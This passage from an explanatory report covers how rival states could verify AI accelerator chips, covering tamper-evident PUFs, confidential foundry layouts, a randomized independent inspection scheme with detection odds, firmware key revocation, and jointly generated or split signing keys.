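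Flashbots suggest a PUF that would leave the silicon visible and react to damage on the back of the chip. An ordinary SRAM PUF would not be enough, because Helfmeier and colleagues found that its pattern survives the removal of most of the chip's thickness.

### Closed foundry data

Inspectors can compare chips with one another to find any that differ. If all the chips have the same alteration, the inspectors need a trustworthy reference, and the obvious one is the layout file. But the layout contains the foundry's confidential building blocks, so the foundry's contracts forbid the design house from publishing it. This is why outsiders can read OpenTitan's code but not the layout of a finished chip.

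A few foundries have published the building blocks for old manufacturing processes. The most advanced of these that Flashbots mentions is a 130-nanometre process, and it estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometres can cost 20 times as much as at 28 nanometres.

Rerunning the design software on the published code would not reliably reproduce the layout. Baker and colleagues note that the software may give a different result each time and can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design.

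Flashbots proposes letting a committee see the confidential files. Its members would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the published list of gates, and that pictures of a sample chip match the layout. Those pictures could serve as the reference for other chips. But the foundry would choose the committee, and a rival state would have little reason to trust a committee that didn't include its own representative. A cryptographic proof could replace the committee's confirmation without revealing the files, but might take too much computation.

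A state with a good laboratory can also photograph a dismantled chip and reconstruct its gates from the pictures. This is slow, but the state doesn't need the foundry's permission.

### Flashbots' inspection process

Flashbots also describe how many independent inspectors could check chips for people who can't do so themselves:

1. The seller lists every chip in a public registry under its public key. Inspectors and buyers register too, and inspectors may have to put up a deposit.
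2. A secure source of random numbers assigns chips to inspectors. If there are too many chips, the inspectors check a random fraction.
3. The inspectors publish signed results. A second inspector examines every chip that failed and a random selection of those that passed.
4. Buyers receive chips at random, so the manufacturer cannot send an altered chip to a chosen customer.
5. After delivery, each chip has to sign a random challenge every few minutes or hours. Some chips go back for another inspection every few months.

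The process depends on an inspection method that does not damage the chip and works with its tamper protection in place. Infrared inspection does not yet meet both conditions. Such a method would find targeted chips much more reliably than destructive sampling. If inspectors check 20 percent of the chips, 70 percent of inspectors are honest, and the honest ones always recognise an alteration, each altered chip has a 14 percent chance of discovery, even without second inspections. The chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips is then 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78 percent, compared with 0.3 percent when 300 samples are destroyed.

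Random allocation relies on the buyers being independent of the manufacturer. If one government controls the manufacturer and all the data centres, an altered chip is useful to it wherever the chip ends up. Random allocation would help more if both states drew their chips from the same pool, because some altered chips would then probably reach the rival's laboratories.

Flashbots expect the threat of discovery to deter manufacturers. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains *R*, and if inspectors discover it, the attacker loses *C*. With a probability of discovery *P*, the attack is worthwhile on average only if

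(1 − *P*)*R* > *PC*

At 78 percent, the gain would have to be more than about 3.5 times the loss. That would probably deter a company with a reputation to protect, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might take the risk.

The repeated challenges can expose a laboratory attack that takes a chip offline for hours. They also produce many false alarms from ordinary failures. If 5 percent of a million chips fail each year, about 137 stop answering every day. The challenges don't detect attacks on a running chip, and may make those attacks easier because the chip uses its key more often. Baker and colleagues add that frequent challenges may not be possible in a data centre disconnected from outside networks for security.

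The registry also doesn't show that the seller has no copies of the keys. Flashbots relies on the chip's design to rule that out, and prefers chips that generate their keys late. If an inspecting state doesn't trust the designer, it will want to take part in generating the key.

### Firmware and revocation under an untrusted designer

Baker and colleagues name two problems with keys when the designer is untrusted. Someone has to generate the chip's private key securely, and the designer must not abuse its usual power to sign firmware updates. They conclude that solving the second appears to require secure key revocation, already a common function of cryptographic systems. Revocation could also transfer the power to approve firmware from the designer to the inspecting state.

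Giving the inspecting state sole control would let it install spyware or sabotage the chips, so requiring signatures from both states would be safer. Both states would also need to confirm that the old verification key no longer works and that the circuit doesn't contain a second one.

The inspecting state also needs reference hashes to recognise approved firmware, and it can't simply accept the ones the designer supplies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce them together by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that keeps the owner's code confidential.

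Revoking a device identity key is simpler, but either side could misuse it. An owner who wanted to stop reporting could claim that its keys had leaked. The agreement should therefore treat a chip with a revoked key as unaccounted for until an inspector has seen it.

If the fault is in the circuit, revocation leaves the inspecting state without a usable report. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would be easier to secure and replace. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also favours such devices, along with a data centre that both sides have verified, and says this is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

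### Generating a key together

In the simplest form of joint key generation, each state sends the chip a random number, and the chip hashes the two numbers together with one of its own to produce the key. The key is unpredictable if at least one of the three numbers is random and secret. But the states cannot see whether the chip used their numbers, so a maliciously designed chip could instead use a key that its designer already knows.

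Elliptic-curve keys make this check possible. Using the shared public point *G*, the chip and an inspector could carry out the following exchange.

1. The chip picks a secret number *x*, computes *X* = *xG*, and sends the hash H(*X*).
2. The inspector picks a random number *y* and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip sends *X*, and the inspector checks it against the hash.
4. The chip uses *d* = *x* + *y* as its private key. The inspector computes the public key *D* = *X* + *yG* and certifies it.

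The two keys match because *dG* = *xG* + *yG*. A chip that did not use *y* could not produce valid signatures for *D*. The private key also cannot have existed before the exchange, because *y* is new. The inspector cannot learn *d* without knowing *x*.

The hash in the first step prevents the chip from choosing *X* after it sees *y*. Otherwise, the chip could take a private key *k* that the designer knows and send *X* = *kG* − *yG*, which would make the public key *kG*.

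The designer might still know *x* in advance, and could then calculate *d* if it recorded *y*. The inspector therefore has to deliver *y* over a direct, shielded connection. This also helps ensure that the inspector is communicating with the chip rather than a computer elsewhere.

Even if all this works, the chip now holds the complete key and could leak it. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature contains a number *ρ*, which the chip calculates from a fresh secret number *k*, and

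*s* = (*z* + *ρd*)/*k*

where *z* is the hash of the message and the division uses modular arithmetic. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate *d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*ρ*. A dishonest chip could choose values of *k* that its designer can predict. Its signatures would look normal, but a single one would give the designer the private key.

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence for the small hardware tokens that people use to log in to websites. The token and the user's browser generate the key and each signature together, without the browser learning the key. Signing together prevents the token from hiding information in the signature. A login takes the token 57 milliseconds instead of 23.

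This protection does not cover leaks through timing or other channels outside the protocol. Such leaks are a bigger problem for AI chips, because the data centre's owner may be working with the designer. The chip could transmit its key through small changes in power use, which the owner could record.

A better approach is to make sure no chip ever has the whole key. For *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips in groups of three, each from a different manufacturer. Each chip creates its own share of the private key, and the group's public key is the sum of the chips' public points. As in the exchange above, the chips send hashes first so that none can adjust its share after receiving the others. All three chips must contribute to a signature, and the key stays secret if at least one is honest.

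If each of three chips has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 percent. The risks are not independent when the chips come from companies that answer to the same government, so two rival states would each need to supply a chip. Either state could then leak its own chip's share of the key, but could not sign alone.

The inspecting state's chip would have to spend years in the rival's data centre, where the owner could try to extract the chip's share of the signing key. The owner would worry that the chip was spying. Either state could stop all attestations by disabling its own chip. The inspecting state's chip would also have to measure the accelerator's firmware itself, because otherwise it might help sign a false report.

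As of December 2026, there appears to be no public prototype in which rival states generate an AI chip's key together. The Baochip-1x makes inspection easier and the smart-card board splits keys between manufacturers, but nobody seems to have combined the two approaches in an AI accelerator.
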